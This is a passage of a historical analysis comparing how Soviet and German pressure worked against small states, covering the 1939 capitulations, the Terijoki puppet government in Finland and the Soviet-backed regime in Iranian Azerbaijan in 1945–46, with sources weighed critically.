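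Hácha could not have kept the Germans out by refusing. Hitler had given the order to march, and some of his troops had crossed the border before the meeting began. Hácha could still decide whether Czechs would shoot at them. In Schelling's terms, Hitler was taking the country by brute force and using the power to hurt to keep the Czechs from resisting. Hácha's signature also let Hitler claim consent, and Germany gained the arms of an intact army, including several hundred tanks. German units used some of those tanks against France a year later.

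### What the leaders hoped to save

The leaders who yielded spoke mostly of survival. Konstantin Päts, Estonia's president, told his cabinet on 25 September that tens of millions would die in the coming war and that fighting Russia would physically destroy the nation. The delegates in Moscow feared the same and saw no point in delaying, because they did not expect their position to improve. Hácha said he thought people would see his decision as understandable in a few years and probably as fortunate in fifty. The Danes would have gained nothing by losing lives in a long battle.

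The leaders who refused to yield cited the law or their distrust of the other side. King Haakon of Norway would not appoint a prime minister who had no support in the country or in parliament. Finnish ministers invoked their country's neutrality and did not believe that Stalin would stop at his first demands.

| | Cost at the time | Later costs |
|---|---|---|
| Czech lands | Almost no dead | Six years of occupation; Germany and its helpers murdered some 78,000 Jews from Bohemia and Moravia |
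| Estonia | No dead | Annexation in 1940; Soviet deportation of about 10,000 people in June 1941 and 20,000 in March 1949 |
| Denmark | At least 16 dead | Five years of occupation, with a Danish government in office until August 1943 |
| Finland | About 26,000 dead, a tenth of the territory and more than 400,000 people displaced | A second war with the Soviet Union in 1941–1944, with over 60,000 more dead; no occupation of the country as a whole |
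| Norway | Roughly 900 soldiers dead | Five years of occupation; about 10,000 dead over the whole war |

These totals do not measure the effect of each decision alone, because later events also affected them. Germany and the Soviet Union fought over Estonia in 1941 and again in 1944, and they would probably have done so whatever Päts had signed. Norway fought and Denmark did not, yet both spent five years under occupation. Denmark's occupation was milder, partly because the Danes had yielded and partly because Germany wanted to keep receiving their farm exports.

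Later events give critics of the Estonian decision a good argument. Molotov had promised to leave Estonia's government, army and economy alone. By the time of the June 1940 ultimatum, Soviet troops were already inside the country, and Estonia had even less chance of resisting. Ants Piip, one of the four men who negotiated the pact, disappeared into the Soviet Union, and Päts died there in captivity in 1956. But this doesn't show that Estonia should have copied Finland, which had a mobilised army and a fortified line. If Estonia had refused on 28 September, 12,500 men would have faced ten times their number the next morning. If there was a better moment to resist, it was probably earlier in the month, when the army could still have mobilised.

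Keyes argues for a third course, in which a population refuses to cooperate with a government that an invader imposes. He thinks Finland offers some support for it, because Finnish workers did not rally to the government that Moscow set up. Their refusal mattered a great deal, but they made it while the Finnish army was keeping the Red Army out of their cities. Estonia is the harder case for the theory, because Soviet troops were already there.

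### Subversion or the military balance?

In neither pair did the attacker have more organised support in the country that yielded, as we would expect if subversion decided the outcome. Communism appealed strongly to industrial workers and the northern poor in Finland, as Rentola (1998) writes in *The Finnish Communists and the Winter War*, while the Estonian party had perhaps 150 members. In October 1939 the Finnish police arrested 272 leading communists and found no organised activity against the government. Some of those arrested said they would defend the country, and the police released most of them within three days. In Denmark and Norway, the local Nazi parties each won only about 1.8 per cent of the vote at the last election before the invasion. Only the party in Norway, which fought the invasion, attempted a coup.

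Estonia had also faced subversion without an invasion. On 1 December 1924, armed communists attacked government buildings and railway stations in Tallinn. Selter, then a lawyer in the war ministry, put their number at 500 agents from Russia and 1,000 local recruits, but other accounts give a total of about 300. The army and police put down the rising within hours. In 1939, when Estonia had hardly any communists left, Moscow got its bases there in four days.

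Slovakia is a partial exception. German support for its separatists helped break up Czechoslovakia and gave Hitler a pretext. But the Czechs had already lost their fortifications, and Hácha yielded because the German army was approaching.

The military balance explains more, though not through troop numbers alone, since all five states were heavily outnumbered. They differed in whether their governments could survive the first few days. German soldiers were at the Danish palace within hours, and Estonia had no mobilised army and no way to bring in help. Finland's government had a month to prepare, and Norway's escaped because a fortress sank a German ship. Some of this was luck or geography, but some followed from earlier choices. Denmark had cut its army, while Finland had spent the previous summer strengthening its defences.

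Some governments fought despite a poor defensive position. The Netherlands was flat, small and next to Germany, but it fought when Germany attacked in May 1940. The Dutch army surrendered after five days, once German aircraft had destroyed the centre of Rotterdam and Germany had threatened to do the same to Utrecht.

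## The Terijoki government in Finland, 1939–1940

When Finland refused the Soviet demands in November 1939, Stalin prepared both an invasion and a new government for the country. He chose as its leader Otto Wille Kuusinen, a Finn who had fled to Soviet Russia after the Reds lost Finland's civil war in 1918. Kuusinen had since become a secretary of the Comintern, the Moscow organisation that directed foreign communist parties. His cabinet became known as the Terijoki government, after the border village where it claimed to be based. The Red Army backed it, but it never governed more than a few nearly empty villages.

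### How the government was made

Kuusinen had few people to choose from. The Communist Party was illegal in Finland, and Stalin's purges had destroyed its leadership in Moscow. Rentola writes that only a tiny group around Kuusinen survived, perhaps by accident. In late September 1939, as Estonia was giving up its bases, Moscow gave this group money and let it write to Finland and Stockholm again. On 10 November Stalin called Kuusinen to his office. Rentola thinks Stalin may have decided to attack that day, while Finnish negotiators were still in Moscow.

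Arvo Tuominen, the Finnish party's general secretary, was living in Stockholm. Kuusinen wrote to him on 13 November, telling him to come to Moscow for an urgent task, but Tuominen declined. According to Keyes, a courier then brought an order from the Soviet Politburo and told Tuominen he was to be prime minister. Tuominen refused again.

Keyes presents Tuominen's refusal as a loyal communist's protest against an imperialist war, and adds that he urged the underground party in Finland to do the same. Rentola, who could use Comintern archives that were closed when Keyes wrote, is more sceptical. Tuominen gave poor health as his reason, and in his memoirs he dated his break with Moscow too early. After the invasion he helped organise Swedish communists who supported the Soviet side. He began to move towards the Social Democrats only after the Red Army had stalled and Finnish workers had ignored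 Kuusinen. His refusal deprived Stalin of a well-known name, but it probably did little to turn Finnish communists against the war.

Without Tuominen, the Comintern could find only five Finns for the cabinet, one of them already retired. Stalin's police had shot all the traditional leaders whom Finnish workers would have known, except Kuusinen. A Finnish-born Red Army general joined the cabinet to command a "people's army", and the Leningrad military district formed a division of ethnic Finns and Karelians for it. The last minister was a Karelian, because the new Finland was to receive part of Soviet Karelia, the region to its east. Officials also searched the labour camps for surviving Finns and found, among others, Kuusinen's son Esa, who became a government secretary.

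On 29 November the Soviet security police issued instructions for guarding the government in Terijoki, a village that Soviet troops had not yet captured. The invasion began the next morning. Moscow newspapers printed an appeal from the Finnish Communist Party, which they claimed to have picked up from an unknown radio station. On 1 December Soviet radio announced the new government. In its declaration, which Time's *Foreign News* reported, the government told Finns to "chase these hangmen" out of the country.

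Kuusinen signed a treaty with Molotov in Moscow on 2 December. It gave the Soviet Union everything Stalin had originally asked of Finland and gave Finland nearly half of Soviet Karelia. The two sides planned to exchange the final documents in Helsinki.

The programme offered poorer Finns lower rents, an annual holiday, the confiscation of large estates and the cancellation of peasants' tax arrears, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *The "Red" Policy* (1939). Finns made fun of its promise of an eight-hour working day, which Finland had introduced in 1917. The historian Ohto Manninen traces this mistake through the drafts in *Kansanrintamalla kansandemokratiaan*. Kuusinen had written that the Finnish government had just lengthened the working day to ten hours for defence, and he promised to return it to eight hours and then reduce it to seven. A Soviet editor, perhaps Molotov, cut the seven-hour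 promise, apparently because conditions in Finland were not supposed to be better than in the Soviet Union.

### What Moscow expected

The Soviet leaders expected a left-wing government at the border to set off a mass movement among Finnish workers and bring down the cabinet in Helsinki. Andrei Zhdanov, the party chief in Leningrad, counted on a revolutionary response that would make the campaign easy, as Rieber (1995) writes in *Zhdanov in Finland*. The Soviet leaders also expected the Finnish army to break up. Soviet radio claimed that rebel soldiers had helped to form the new government, which called on other soldiers to join them.

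The Red Army planned to reach Helsinki, and Oulu in the north, within two weeks. Manninen found instructions, apparently written by Kuusinen, for what his representatives should do in each captured town.

1. They would hand out the government's publications, find out what people wanted and set up a temporary militia.
2. They would form a Communist Party committee and call a meeting of the local workers' association to remove its leaders. If the first meeting went badly, they would hold another.
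3. Once they were sure of the result, they would call a public meeting to found a "people's front". The party and the captured organisations would send their own delegates to its committee, so that the public meeting could not decide who had the majority.
4. The committee would run the town for a time and hand over "enemies of the people" to the authorities. Later it would put forward candidates for parliament.

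This procedure didn't require an uprising. Kuusinen did not explain how to make the second meeting go well, but Manninen points out that Red Army units would have been in every town. An editor removed the word "communists" from the title, probably because some places would have none. Zhdanov used much the same methods in Estonia in the summer of 1940, after Soviet troops had occupied the country. By February 1940, the organisers had set up committees in about 15 villages in Finland, but most of the inhabitants had already left.

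### Why Moscow misjudged Finnish opinion

Rieber blames the enthusiasm of Finnish exiles who had lost touch with their country. Kuusinen had not lived there for two decades. Yet he had judged it correctly only a couple of months before the crisis, when, according to Rentola, he saw no signs of a revolution there. He changed his mind when Stalin's policy changed, and by October he was writing that the workers had a clear opportunity to remove the whole system.

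Tuominen sent him false encouragement. On 26 October he reported from Stockholm that the secret party organisation was in place and that discontented soldiers were deserting. Comintern officials had the report translated for the Soviet leadership. Rentola thinks Tuominen still expected Finland to give in, in which case nobody would have tested his claims.

Soviet intelligence was also poor. The Soviet police had recalled and shot the previous station chiefs in Helsinki, and their replacements arrived less than three weeks before the invasion. On 12 November, the Soviet legation reported that Finnish reservists were grumbling and discipline was weakening, but also that the government, including the Social Democrats, was encouraging armed resistance. In Moore's interview *Finland's Winter War of 1939 with Kimmo Rentola*, Rentola said that officials in authoritarian states are safer reporting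 what they think the boss wants to hear. Lev Mekhlis, the head of the Red Army's political administration, believed that Finnish workers and peasants would greet the troops with flowers.

Stalin also received better advice. Rieber writes that Marshal Shaposhnikov, one of Stalin's senior commanders, predicted long and bitter fighting. General Meretskov, who commanded the Leningrad district, thought a short campaign was unrealistic. Stalin chose the short campaign anyway. The easy occupation of eastern Poland in September had encouraged him, so the false reports about Finland may only have confirmed what he already believed.

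### What Finnish communists did

The Finnish police learned much about communist opinion from the 272 people they arrested in October. In Kuopio, once known as the "Moscow of Finland", the police reported that even communists now wanted to defend the country or were at least loyal to the government. One man who had trained as an officer in the Red Army said he would take up a rifle for Finland. A former organiser for the party's central committee said that Soviet policy had "distinct imperialist features". People under arrest have a reason to sound loyal, but the police had found no organised activity to contradict what they said. The Social Democrats in the cabinet insisted that the prisoners be released quickly.

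During the war the police made 199 political arrests, all for past activities or things people had said. Rentola found no case of a civilian arrested for trying to obstruct the war effort. But the police were able to catch saboteurs. They arrested hundreds of communists for sabotage and related activities when Finland fought alongside Germany against the Soviet Union in 1941–1944, and many of those arrested were executed.

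The contrast suggests that these communists judged the two wars differently, but the Soviets' treatment of deserters also changed. During the Winter War, the Soviets arrested the few communist soldiers who came over to them, despite Kuusinen's appeals, and shot some as spies. In 1941 they welcomed Finnish deserters and trained them in sabotage.

Some Finnish communists wanted to help Kuusinen's government. Young members in Kemi, Tampere and the area around Helsinki were ready to some degree for guerrilla action, but they had no weapons or contacts. They also doubted they were doing the right thing, and the Red Army's failures discouraged them further. Political prisoners at Riihimäki planned to mutiny when Soviet troops came near, but the troops never did. A faster advance might therefore have brought Kuusinen some of the support he lacked.

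Most communists of military age fought for Finland. One soldier, the son of a minister in the Terijoki government, stayed at the front until army security found out who his father was. Mauri Ryömä, a doctor and magazine editor, was the only left-wing leader who made a significant public criticism of the Helsinki government. He wrote an open letter blaming the Social Democrats for the war, and the police arrested him.

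### Why Moscow's appeal failed

Rentola gives several reasons, two of which go back to 1937. Before then, Rentola writes, the mood among Finnish communists had been utterly different. Many had relatives in the Soviet Union. That year the Soviet authorities cut off their letters, and the few refugees who got back to Finland told terrible stories about the purges. Also in 1937, Finland's Social Democrats and the farmers' party formed a government together for the first time. Trade unions recovered and social reforms began, so left-wing workers had more to defend. It is hard to tell which change mattered more because they happened at about the same time.

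Soviet bombing made things worse for Kuusinen. When Ryömä's wife telephoned to say that Soviet aircraft were bombing Helsinki, he told her they were only dropping leaflets. Bombs hit workers' districts heavily in the first days, and Soviet radio denied it. One Helsinki worker who remained a faithful party member said he could accept bombing the bourgeoisie, "but shooting workers is too much". The bombing must have made Moscow's promises sound absurd to people whose homes had burned, but it cannot explain the loyalty that the police had already found in October.

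### How the puppet government backfired

In the autumn the dispute had been about territory, and even Mannerheim had favoured concessions. The announcement of a new government in Terijoki made it a dispute about whether Finland would stay independent, which left much less room for disagreement among Finns.

The Terijoki government also hindered negotiations. Finland formed a new cabinet on 1 December, with Risto Ryti as prime minister and the Social Democratic leader Väinö Tanner as foreign minister, partly to make peace easier. When the Swedish envoy raised the possibility of negotiations on 4 December, Molotov answered that the Soviet Union did not recognise Ryti's government. He told the League of Nations that his country was not at war with Finland, since it had a treaty with Kuusinen's government. The League expelled the Soviet Union on 14 December.

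The first useful contact came through Hella Wuolijoki, a left-wing playwright who travelled to Stockholm in January to see her friend Alexandra Kollontai, the Soviet envoy. After two months of war, Stalin accepted the government he was fighting as a partner in talks. On 29 January Molotov told the Finns, through Sweden, that he had no objection in principle to an agreement with Ryti and Tanner.

Kuusinen's cabinet was only one reason for the delay. In December Finnish troops had used the forests to cut up Soviet columns on the narrow roads, and Keyes suggests that the humiliated Red Army wanted time to restore its reputation. In January Johan Laidoner, the head of the Estonian army, told a German diplomat that Kuusinen's government was no real obstacle to peace, since Stalin would drop it without hesitation if that suited him.

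### An army that was stopped

The Terijoki government failed even though it had far more force behind it than most successful puppet governments needed, which counts against the idea that coercive backing is enough by itself. Its head, Otto Kuusinen, had no army in control of Helsinki. In Estonia, Soviet troops were all over the country, and Zhdanov's new government took office within days of their arrival in June 1940.

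To test whether takeovers work when force prevails, we need evidence that force prevailed other than the takeover's success, such as whether the army held the capital and the main towns. Otherwise the claim is circular. In Finland the Red Army held neither the capital nor the main towns, so by this test Kuusinen's failure is unsurprising.

But Finnish opinion probably helped stop the Red Army. Workers served in the Finnish army, and nobody blew up the railways behind the front. If communists had turned to sabotage in 1939, as some did after 1941, the defence would have been weaker, though we can't know by how much. It is therefore hard to separate the Terijoki government's political failure from the Red Army's military one.

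Keyes argues that the Terijoki government came very close to success. The Red Army attacked again on 11 February with fresh divisions, and by early March the Finnish defences were near collapse. Moscow was also still using Kuusinen. On 23 February Soviet propagandists dropped a newspaper over Finnish troops containing Kuusinen's *The People's Government of Finland Greets the Red Army* (1940), which predicted complete victory soon. In March Molotov warned the Finns that if they refused his terms he would sign a final treaty with Kuusinen instead. The Finns signed on the night of 12 March, and Molotov announced later that month that the People's Government had dissolved itself.

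The documents that Manninen found support Keyes's view that Kuusinen was more than a propaganda device, since they show that Stalin's officials had made detailed plans for him to govern. Keyes is less convincing when he says that Stalin gave up the plan only at the last minute. Molotov had agreed to deal with Helsinki two weeks before the February offensive, when the Red Army had gained little despite its losses. Stalin may have kept Kuusinen after that mainly as a threat to get better terms.

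Even if Keyes is right about the timing, his argument does not show that subversion was any more effective. Kuusinen's support in Finland barely grew between December and March, and he was closer to power in March because the Red Army was closer to Helsinki.

Keyes and Rentola think Stalin stopped because he feared a war with Britain and France. The two countries were preparing an expedition to Finland through Norway and Sweden, and the French wanted to bomb the Soviet oilfields at Baku. The expedition was badly planned, and the number of men Britain and France promised ranged from 6,000 to 57,000. In April 1940 Stalin complained that his intelligence services had reported British and French plans of attack that were never carried out.

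## Iranian Azerbaijan, 1945–1946

The Red Army never reached the cities that Kuusinen's government was supposed to run in Finland, but it had held the cities of north-western Iran since August 1941. The government that Moscow sponsored there ruled for a year, the last seven months without Soviet troops in the province. The party and its leaders stayed the same throughout, so the case comes close to a before-and-after test of what the troops contributed.

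### How Moscow founded the party

In September 1944 a Soviet commission went to Tehran to ask for a sixty-year oil concession in northern Iran, but the prime minister declined to sign. Gasanly's *Iranian Azerbaijan*, a history that draws heavily on the Baku archives, argues that Stalin then took up the cause of Iran's Azeris to get the oil. Mir Jafar Bagirov, who ran Soviet Azerbaijan, also hoped to unite the Azeris on both sides of the border.

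On 6 July 1945 the Soviet Politburo ordered Bagirov to create an "Azerbaijan Democratic Party" and a separatist movement for it to lead (Wilson Center Digital Archive, *Decree of the CC CPSU Politburo to Mir Bagirov*, 1945). He was to start three newspapers and an illustrated magazine, with a combined print run of at least 30,000, and he received a million foreign-currency roubles. The Politburo also chose the movement's slogans: land for the peasants, public works for the unemployed, better water supplies, schools and courts in local languages, and at least half of the province's taxes spent locally. It told Bagirov to form "combat groups" and give them foreign-made weapons, presumably so that nobody could trace the weapons to the Soviet Union.

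Bagirov chose Ja'far Pishevari to lead the party, "at least for the time being". Pishevari had been a Communist official in Soviet Azerbaijan, had spent ten years in an Iranian prison and was now editing a newspaper in Tehran. The party announced itself on 3 September and took over the provincial branch of the Tudeh, Iran's pro-Soviet party. The Tudeh's leaders wrote to Moscow that all the Soviet Union's enemies together could not have invented anything more damaging.

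In October Moscow replaced "separatism" with "autonomy" in its instructions, but it also sent more men. Bagirov and Ivan Maslennikov, the commander of the Baku military district, listed 21 security officers and 75 guerrillas in *Message from Bagirov and Maslennikov to Beria on Arming the Autonomous Movement* (1945). The officers were to organise armed detachments and "liquidate" gendarmes, policemen and Iranian army officers who got in the way. The officers travelled as deputies to the Soviet military commandants in each town, and the guerrillas as privates in the same offices, so the occupation concealed them as well as protecting them.

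These men joined a much larger group. Bagirov (1946), in *Concerning the Participation of Party, Soviet, Cultural, Military, and Other Workers*, wrote that Baku had sent more than 1,400 people since 1941 and that 700 were still there. He also wrote that the workers had taken a direct part in combat operations, but he was recommending 500 of them for medals, so he may have exaggerated what they did.

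### How the party took the province

In November 1945 the Iranian government sent troops towards Tabriz. Two of Stalin's senior military men, Nikolai Bulganin and Alexander Antonov, advised him not to object. Stalin overruled them, and Antonov ordered the Soviet commanders to stop any Iranian unit that tried to enter their zone. The column got no further than Sharafabad. According to the State Department's *November 19 to December 31, 1945*, the United States proposed on 23 November that all foreign troops leave Iran by 1 January, and Moscow refused.

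With the Iranian army shut out, the party faced only local forces. Gasanly writes that its leaders were convinced they could cope with the police and gendarmes as long as Iran's troops stayed away. The Red Army deterred Tehran, while the party's own armed units compelled the local forces inside the province.

A congress of 687 delegates met in Tabriz on 20 November and demanded autonomy. The party claimed that more than a million people had helped choose them. Krutikhin, in *How Iranian Azerbaijan narrowly avoided becoming the USSR's "new territory"*, cites a Tudeh veteran who put the number at no more than 150,000, at 180 rallies. Elections to a provincial parliament followed within days, and women voted for the first time in Iran's history. In a 26-word telegram early on 5 December, Molotov approved the plan for a government (Molotov, 1945, *Telegram to Bagirov from Molotov on National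 Committee Proposal*). The parliament opened a week later and made Pishevari prime minister.

His men, backed by the Red Army, then disarmed the Iranian garrisons. Krutikhin writes that only the garrison at Rezaiyeh (now Urmia) fought. *Persian Scene*, a news report of 24 December on Papers Past, says that Ardabil had surrendered and that officers from the Tabriz garrison had reached Tehran unharmed. Meanwhile, Kurdish leaders under Qazi Muhammad set up a smaller Soviet-backed republic at Mahabad, to the south-west. It fell a year later, within days of Tabriz.

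### How much support the government had

In its public appeal, the new government promised to preserve Iran's territory and respect private property (Bagirov and Maslennikov, 1945, *Message from Bagirov and Maslennikov, Forwarding 'An Appeal of the National Government'*). But on 23 December its leaders privately asked Bagirov to help them found an independent republic and then join it to Soviet Azerbaijan.

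The government made Azerbaijani the official language, issued its own currency and took over the banks. It divided state land and some private estates among the peasants. It also executed some landowners and other opponents.

Many people must have welcomed the schools and the land, since the Politburo had based its slogans on existing grievances. Soviet operatives wrote in October 1945 that the movement was growing ever broader (*Message to Bagirov on a Visit to Southern Azerbaijan*, Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1945). But they were reporting to the man who had sent them, and Stalin had received similar good news about Finland in 1939. Like Kuniholm, *Geopolitical Analysis of Azerbaijan Autonomous Movement* rejects the view that the party was merely a Soviet creation, which "fits the facts too neatly". The Soviet documents show that Moscow founded the party, but they cannot show why thousands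 of people joined it.

### The withdrawal and the oil agreement

A 1942 treaty required Soviet troops to leave Iran by 2 March 1946. Ahmad Qavam, who became Iran's prime minister in January, spent more than two weeks around that date negotiating in Moscow. Stalin told him that the troops would stay to strengthen Qavam's position, since he might lose his post without them. Qavam answered that he might lose it if they stayed.

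Qavam had a better argument. Iranian law forbade oil negotiations while foreign troops were in the country, and Qavam said he could not hold elections for a more favourable parliament until they left. Moscow therefore could not keep its troops in Iran and also gain a legal claim to the oil. Molotov lowered his demand from a concession to a joint company in which the Soviet side would own 51 per cent. Stalin told Qavam that the Azeris had gone too far and had no business appointing a defence minister.

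The talks ended without an agreement, and Soviet armour began to move. On 7 March Rossow, the American vice-consul in Tabriz, described "a full scale combat deployment", with tanks heading towards Tehran (Rossow, 1946, *The Vice Consul at Tabriz (Rossow) to the Secretary of State*). The British had told the secretary of state, Byrnes, that only two fresh columns had arrived, and he asked for a check (Byrnes, 1946). The British embassy in Tehran replied that Rossow had not exaggerated.

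Then Stalin changed course. At 1.40 p.m. on 24 March, he and Antonov sent an order for the army to start leaving that day and to finish between 30 April and 10 May. The garrison at Karaj, close to Tehran, had to leave by that evening. Gasanly prints the order in the second part of *Iranian Azerbaijan*. On the night of 4 April, Qavam and the Soviet ambassador, Ivan Sadchikov, exchanged letters about the oil company, the withdrawal and Azerbaijan. Ashurov reported to Moscow from Tehran that Qavam's ministers had raised their offer on Azerbaijani-language teaching from four school grades to five. The last Soviet troops left by about 8 May.

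Bagirov had warned the Tabriz leaders on 14 March that this might happen. When he met them again on 28 March, they told him they feared that Qavam would break his promises and stir up a civil war, though they did not fear the Iranian army. They thought only Soviet mediation could protect them. Pishevari had been interior minister in 1920 of a Soviet-backed republic in Gilan, a province on the Caspian coast, and he compared their position to that of Gilan, which Moscow had also abandoned.

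### What Moscow took away

The Soviet army also took weapons with it. In April Bagirov and Maslennikov proposed that Pishevari disband his army if Tehran would not take it over. He would give the Iranians as many weapons as his men had seized from them in December and send the rest to the Soviet Union. Some of the *fedai*, the party's volunteer militia, would remain as a secret force.

In the spring Pishevari complained bitterly to Sadchikov. "If allowed I shall capture Tehran," he said. Sadchikov asked how many men he had, and Pishevari counted about 10,000 soldiers and 15,000 volunteers. He said he had also had aircraft and tanks, but they had been taken from him. Sadchikov thought this force was far too small to take the capital, and he warned that a clash would draw in the great powers and start another world war. Pishevari replied that no one needed to take his side and said "we shall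 fight on our own."

The Soviet withdrawal may have been incomplete. In April the British consul in Tabriz reported that Soviet officers in civilian clothes were staying behind as army instructors and perhaps as police chiefs (relayed in Farquhar 1946, *Persia; Azerbaijan; Persia-Russian & Persia-Turkish Frontier*). *Time* wrote that plenty of Soviet equipment remained and repeated rumours of Russians in Azerbaijani uniform. If these reports were right, the Azerbaijani government fell later that year despite some remaining Soviet help.

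### Stalin's letter of 8 May

Stalin answered Pishevari's complaints in the letter of 8 May, which he sent to Sadchikov with instructions to read it aloud but not hand it over. He told Pishevari that he could have counted on success if the Soviet troops had stayed. But Stalin said they had to leave because the British and Americans were using the Soviet presence to justify keeping their own troops in places such as Egypt, Greece, China and Iceland. He argued that withdrawing would remove that justification and help liberation movements elsewhere.

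He then told Pishevari to exploit the quarrel between Qavam and Iran's pro-British politicians. Stalin said that if Pishevari behaved reasonably, he could win legal recognition for most of what he already had, with Soviet "moral support". Stalin answered the charge that Moscow had praised the Azeris highly and then abandoned them by saying that a movement had to go beyond its minimum demands to frighten a government into concessions. This comes close to admitting that he had used the Tabriz government as a threat. Gasanly calls the letter a smokescreen because it does not mention oil.

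Stalin may have written the line about the troops to console Pishevari, but Sergei Kavtaradze, a Soviet diplomat who had led the oil commission, had said much the same in August 1945, before Pishevari needed consoling. Kavtaradze wanted the troops to stay at all costs. He advised his superiors that a withdrawal would encourage Iran's "reactionary forces", discourage the pro-Soviet organisations and endanger the plans for autonomy. Stalin gave foreign armies similar weight when he considered France, where the troops were American and British.

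His other prediction, that moral support would be enough to keep the gains, lasted seven months.

### The collapse

On 13 June Pishevari's side accepted an agreement that turned its parliament into a provincial council, as Qatar Digital Library's *Persia. Azerbaijan* notes. The Azerbaijani leaders later said they had also dissolved their government, accepted a governor-general and other officials chosen by Tehran, and turned 4,000 of the *fedai* into gendarmes while sending the rest home. They had agreed to merge their army with Iran's and had handed back the town of Zanjan. They said government supporters then murdered party members and their families there.

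Qavam became bolder in the autumn. On 19 October he formed a cabinet without the Tudeh ministers he had appointed earlier. According to Allen (1946), in *The Ambassador in Iran (Allen) to the Secretary of State*, an American diplomat told Qavam in November that Kurdish leaders, including Qazi Muhammad, felt let down by the Soviets and would join an attack on Tabriz if Tehran promised to treat the tribes better. On 24 November Qavam, expecting resistance, told Allen that he would send troops into the province.

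Moscow advised the Tabriz leaders to protest and to invite observers to the coming elections, but they wanted weapons. In a letter of 2 December, which Bagirov (1946) forwarded in *Message from Bagirov to Stalin with Reply of the Azerbaijani Democrats*, they reported 37,000 government troops around them, with aircraft and armoured cars. They had four cannon without shells, and no rifles for the peasants and workers who were asking to fight. Bagirov backed the request, but only for defence, and wanted Moscow to forbid any attack.

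The Iranian army advanced at 7 a.m. on 4 December. The next day Bagirov asked to see Stalin, who sent no help. On 11 December the Soviet vice-consul gave the leaders in Tabriz Stalin's instruction. Stalin wrote that Qavam had a formal right to send troops anywhere in Iran and that further armed resistance was "pointless, useless, and unprofitable". He told them to announce that they did not object to the troops coming in to keep order during the elections. Pishevari disagreed, resigned and left the city.

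The American consul, Sutton (1946), reported in *The Consul at Tabriz (Sutton) to the Secretary of State* that the government "crumbled in a few hours" that day. Party members, soldiers and their families fled towards the Soviet border. On 12 December Bagirov asked Stalin whether to drive them off with guns or let them through. The Soviets opened the crossings until 19 December and admitted 5,784 people, then turned back those who came later. By 20 December the Iranian army held the whole province.

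Nobody knows how many people died in the reprisals, and the two totals given here need better evidence. Gasanly writes that military courts sentenced hundreds of soldiers and militiamen to death, and that more than 30,000 people died within days. The 30,000 figure comes from a letter that Maryam Firuz, a Tudeh leader, sent to the Soviet Central Committee ten years later. It exceeds the total number of soldiers and volunteers Pishevari had claimed to have in the spring. Krutikhin gives a figure of up to 20,000 people executed without trial, which includes the Kurdish republic, but cites only unnamed reports.

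### American pressure

American policy is the best-known explanation for the Soviet withdrawal, partly because of a story President Truman told. In 1952 he said he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, then admitted he had used the wrong word. Later versions went further. In 1980 Senator Henry Jackson published one in which Truman threatened to use the atomic bomb unless the Red Army left within 48 hours. Krutikhin repeats another, from a former Soviet official, with a 24-hour deadline and Moscow as the target. Gasanly found no document supporting any of these accounts.

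The documented pressure was milder. On 6 March the United States sent a note saying that it "cannot remain indifferent" to the troops' presence (reproduced in Papers Past, *U.S. Note to Russia*), and it encouraged Iran to complain to the UN Security Council. The council was due to take up the complaint on 25 March, a day after Stalin's order, so he may have wanted to avoid a public defeat. But Bagirov had told the Tabriz leaders on 14 March that the troops might withdraw, and Gasanly thinks Stalin decided soon after Qavam left Moscow. Gasanly found nothing in the Soviet archives to clarify why, and the letter of 8 May gives only the reasons Stalin chose to tell Pishevari. In *Revisiting the Iranian Crisis of 1946*, Fawcett (2014) thinks the main governments' motives still need study.

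Washington's support probably mattered more in December. According to Allen, the Shah told the American ambassador that the movement had collapsed above all because everyone was convinced the United States stood behind Iran. The Shah had an obvious reason to flatter the ambassador. Le Rougetel (1946) reported in *Persian Situation* on the morning of the advance that the Americans had told Qavam he was justified in sending troops, but Qavam had announced his decision ten days earlier.

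In the autumn of 1946, the Soviet ambassador also repeatedly warned the Shah and Qavam that Moscow would not remain indifferent if Iranian troops moved into Azerbaijan. A Soviet army was still just across the border, but the Shah had said privately in October that he did not believe it would invade, and it did not. A year earlier, the Iranian government had not had to guess whether Soviet soldiers would come, because they were already on the road to Tabriz.

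### Qavam's bargain

Qavam's oil agreement gave Stalin a reason to withdraw his troops and then a reason not to send them back. The oil company needed a new parliament's approval, which Moscow could hardly expect while it armed rebels against Tehran. On 12 December, as the refugees gathered at the border, the Soviet Foreign Ministry sent Iran a note about the oil agreement that did not mention the refugees. Kuliyev, the Soviet vice-consul in Tabriz, had warned that Qavam's good will guaranteed nothing. In October 1947 the new parliament declared the agreement invalid.

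Qavam's skill as a negotiator does not fully explain his success against the Soviet army. In late March he told the American ambassador that he thought the oil concession was inevitable, so he may have been playing for time without knowing how it would end. His bargain also worked only because Stalin wanted oil more than Tabriz. A Soviet leader set on annexation would have had little use for the Iranian parliament's consent.

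### Weak roots, or an order to stop

Sutton thought the people of the province had no wish to fight for the government, and he had never seen so many smiling faces in Tabriz as on the day after it fell. Ten days earlier, the party's leaders had claimed that peasants and workers were begging for rifles. Both accounts should be treated with some caution, because the leaders were asking for arms and the crowd had good reason to look happy with a victorious army approaching.

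How the party's men behaved when the Iranian army came is better evidence, and it came three times.

| | November 1945 | April 1946 | December 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet troops | In control of the roads | Leaving | Gone since May |
| Iranian move | A column towards Tabriz | Attacks from Takab and Saqqez | A general advance |
| Resistance | The Red Army turned it back | Militia held for at least four days, with heavy losses | Ended on Moscow's instruction after a week |

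The April fighting suggests that some of the militia would fight hard. Relying on Pishevari's account, Bagirov and Maslennikov (1946) reported in *Letter from Bagirov to Stalin and Molotov about Qavam delaying talks* that Iranian troops with artillery and mortars had failed to break through. They suspected that Qavam wanted to test Pishevari's defences and stir up disorder inside the province. But Soviet soldiers were still in the province, which may have made the Iranians careful.

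By December the movement had lost Soviet protection. On Moscow's advice it had also given up territory, sent most of its militia home and accepted Tehran's officials, and Moscow had taken the movement's heavy weapons. Then Stalin told it to stop resisting. His instruction arrived on the day the movement's government fell, so we cannot know whether the militia would otherwise have held out in the mountains for a month, as its leaders promised, or given up that week.

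The case nevertheless counts against the idea that propaganda and reform could have replaced the Soviet troops. For seven months after the troops left, the movement still had its party, its radio station and the credit for its schools and land reform, but these did not keep the Iranian army out. It would have been a fairer test of local support if the Soviet government had left Pishevari his tanks and let him fight.

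## The French and Italian communist parties, 1944–1948

Unlike the government in Tabriz, the French and Italian communist parties never had Soviet troops to protect them. But they had more members, voters, trade unions, cabinet posts and former resistance fighters who had kept their guns than the communists in most of Eastern Europe. If a party loyal to a foreign power could take over a state without an army behind it, these two should have had the best chance.

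| | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|
| Members | About 1 million in 1948 | More than 2 million in 1948 |
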